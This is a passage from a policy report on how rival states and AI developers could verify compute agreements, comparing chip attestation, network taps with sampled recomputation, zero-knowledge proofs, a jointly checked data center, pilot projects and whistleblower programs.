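Huawei could provide its own signing keys and certificates, but an American developer would trust them about as little as a Chinese developer trusts Nvidia's. Huawei is subject to Chinese intelligence law, and the United States has restricted its access to American technology since 2019. Testing Huawei's chips could also be legally risky for an American attestor, because the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips might violate export rules.

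The two vendors can't easily vouch for each other's hardware either. A Chinese institute might offer to add its own certificate to Nvidia's equipment, for example, but Nvidia does not support outside certificates on the separate security chips that protect some of its systems (Nvidia, 2026). A second certificate would add little anyway unless the institute could inspect the design and watch the factory install the keys.

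### Six approaches and a dishonest vendor

Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale computing (thousands of AI chips running for months). Five of the six can still produce evidence if the chip vendor is dishonest.

| Approach | What it uses | If the chip vendor is dishonest |
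|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed reports and logs from the AI chips | Fails, because the vendor controls the evidence |
| Network taps | Devices that record data passing between chips | Can work if someone else makes the taps and the computers that analyze the records |
| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power use | Can work, but the verifier must measure the chips' performance itself |
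| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | Unaffected |
| Staff interviews | Employees' answers, checked for inconsistencies | Unaffected |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Mostly unaffected, but hard for a third party to check |

Baker and colleagues think that each approach could verify compliance on its own if states developed it fully. For now, they expect that a determined state could evade the technical approaches. The three that rely on people need less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain. The effectiveness of whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

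Comparing a chip's physical layout with its published design could in principle expose a dishonest vendor. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so two rival governments might find it much easier to start with a simpler device.

### Network taps and recomputation

A network tap is a device on a cable that copies the traffic or keeps fingerprints of it. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators can add taps to any existing AI data center. Operators can later check the records against what the developer claimed to be doing.

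In one version, the taps keep only fingerprints and the developer stores the full data. After a day's work, the verifier picks some records at random. The developer must supply the model, code and inputs that produced them, and can't substitute others because the fingerprints wouldn't match. A separate computer that both sides trust then reruns that work and compares the results.

The verifier doesn't need to rerun much. If the developer has misreported 1% of the recorded work, a random sample of 300 pieces has a 95% chance of including at least one misreported piece. If only 0.1% is misreported, the verifier needs to sample about 3,000 pieces for the same chance.

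Two runs of the same model can differ slightly even when nobody cheats, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In late 2025 Karvonen and colleagues published DiFR, a method that allows for these differences. It fixes the random choices a model makes when it writes, then measures how far the recorded text departs from what the declared model would have written. In their tests, it could detect a heavily compressed substitute for a model from about 300 tokens (word fragments) of output.

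Recomputation confirms the work the developer declares, but the verifier also needs to know whether the cluster did anything else. Power meters can help by showing how busy the chips were, but a developer could still hide training by overstating how many chips its declared work needs. Suppose it says its customers' requests keep the whole cluster busy, when an efficient program could handle them on 80% of the chips. It could then use the other 20% for secret training. Baker and colleagues say that verifiers still need better estimates of how efficiently a cluster can do a given job, and better tests for code or data that a developer has designed to fool a partial rerun.

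The taps could be rigged, so the two sides would need to build or inspect them together. They could agree on a simple public design, manufacture 20 taps, take ten apart at random and install the rest. If one side had rigged five, and taking a tap apart always revealed the tampering, the chance of missing all five would be less than 2%. The two sides could also each install their own tap on the same cable and compare records.

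Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between them. This protects a customer's data, but it would also make a tap on those links nearly useless unless the developer supplied the keys.

### Checking that a cluster only ran inference

Verification tools might prove, for example, that a cluster only ran inference and did not train a new model, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. This claim matters for a slowdown. Suppose OpenAI promises to run only inference on 100,000 Nvidia chips in Texas for six months, and Moonshot has to rely on that promise.

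In the vendor-signed scheme, OpenAI and Moonshot agree on a program that can run a finished model but can't change it. OpenAI loads the program on every server, and the processors and Nvidia chips sign reports that it is running. Moonshot checks the reports at startup and at random times afterward.

In the tap-and-recompute scheme, OpenAI can use its own software. Taps record the traffic between servers, and a trusted computer reruns samples of the declared work. Large training runs are hard to hide from the taps because the servers must keep exchanging updates to the model. Training within a single server would escape them, but would take far too long for a frontier model.

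| | Vendor-signed scheme | Tap-and-recompute scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What Moonshot must believe | Nvidia and the processor vendor are honest, and no government has made them cheat | The taps cover every cable between servers, and nobody has altered them |
| | The agreed program can't train a model | The trusted computer reruns the samples correctly |
| | OpenAI has not tampered with the chips | The declared work accounts for the cluster's full capacity |
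| | Every chip in the cluster is sending reports | No unrecorded equipment is connected to the cluster |
| What OpenAI must believe | The agreed program does not leak its model | The taps do not send out its traffic |
| | The reports reveal nothing sensitive about its hardware | The trusted computer does not leak its model or customers' messages |

The vendor-signed scheme requires more trust from Moonshot, which can't inspect Nvidia's chips or see what Washington has ordered. Taps and recomputation require more trust from OpenAI, because its model has to run on a computer it doesn't fully control. OpenAI could at least examine that computer beforehand, but Moonshot would have no comparable way to examine Nvidia. If the roles were reversed and Moonshot used Nvidia chips, an American reader would probably accept the signed reports, and Moonshot would fear what else the chips might send.

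Both schemes also depend on what the promise covers. For example, a model runs inference when it attempts practice problems during reinforcement learning. OpenAI could run these attempts in Texas, send the results to another site and train a new model there. The Texas cluster would still have run only inference. The promise would need to cover what OpenAI does with the outputs, and the verifier would need to know about the other site.

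### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, rivals would not need to trust any chip vendor. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model. It then produces a mathematical proof that a particular answer came from that model. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the model's parameters. Dong's proposal relies partly on this kind of cryptography.

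The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced a proof for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model in less than 15 minutes. The pass normally takes under a second, so the proof took at least hundreds of times longer. Proving that a developer trained a model correctly is much harder. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, 100,000 times as many, and training such models takes a very large number of steps.

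A developer could reduce the computing that proofs require by proving only a few random pieces of its work. But a proof that the declared calculation is correct can't rule out other calculations, so the verifier would still need taps, power meters or people to look for undeclared work.

### The jointly checked data center

Harack and colleagues suggest dividing the job between two kinds of hardware. Narrow-purpose devices would monitor the developers' own data centers, and a separate data center that both sides had checked would run private computations on the evidence. For example, OpenAI could send it an encrypted sample of work, and Moonshot would learn only whether the sample matched OpenAI's declaration.

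This center would be much smaller than the clusters it checked because it would rerun only samples of their computations. The two sides could therefore use older or slower chips that they had inspected together. They would still have to prevent later tampering, and a leak from the center could expose several developers' most valuable secrets at once.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites and that algorithms may improve quickly. Their estimate is fairly encouraging for a treaty but less so for a promise that developers want to exchange in 2027.

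### Pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing

Two companies are trying parts of this on real hardware. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a recomputation system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped, which would help show that no hidden program remains.

Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. Amodo reports that a government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the methods, controls the test plan and publishes the results even when they are negative. This is a good arrangement because Lucid sells verification and so benefits from favorable findings. The company had about 15 staff when it closed a $13 million funding round in November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet*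 (2026).

As of late 2026, neither pilot is publicly known to have shown that its system can catch a determined cheat. Both suggest that engineers can install the equipment on real servers, which is useful but much easier. The pilots are also small. A rack typically holds 32 to 64 H200s, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would have roughly 1,500 to 3,000 times as many. Larger clusters also create problems, such as traffic too fast to record in full and repairs that give technicians a reason to open the machines.

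The pilots also lack an agreed claim to test. Amodo says some tools work for several claims while others suit only one, and asks companies and governments which claims matter most. OpenAI and Moonshot could help by agreeing on a precise definition of "only inference" for the engineers to test, which they could do without showing each other anything.

### Promises that leave no trace in a computer

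Better hardware would help check Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro. Taps and recomputation could link a fingerprinted dataset to the training run, and a program in a jointly checked data center could then search that dataset for cyberattack material. But people would still have to decide borderline cases and check that the program handled them correctly.

Other commitments leave little or no evidence in a computation. A developer might promise to report serious incidents, to protect employees who raise concerns, or to let its safety team delay a release for reasons other than a test score. The White House Accord includes a commitment to have an independent board committee receive safety reports, but a cluster's records can't show whether the committee took a report seriously or whether a manager told an engineer not to write one.

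Undeclared data centers are also a problem for the hardware, since a verifier can't tap a cable it doesn't know about. Employees may be the best source of information about these sites. If 50 people knew about a secret cluster and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 64%. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.2%, that would fall to about 10%. Developers who want their rivals to believe them would therefore need to protect whistleblowers even if they had excellent taps.
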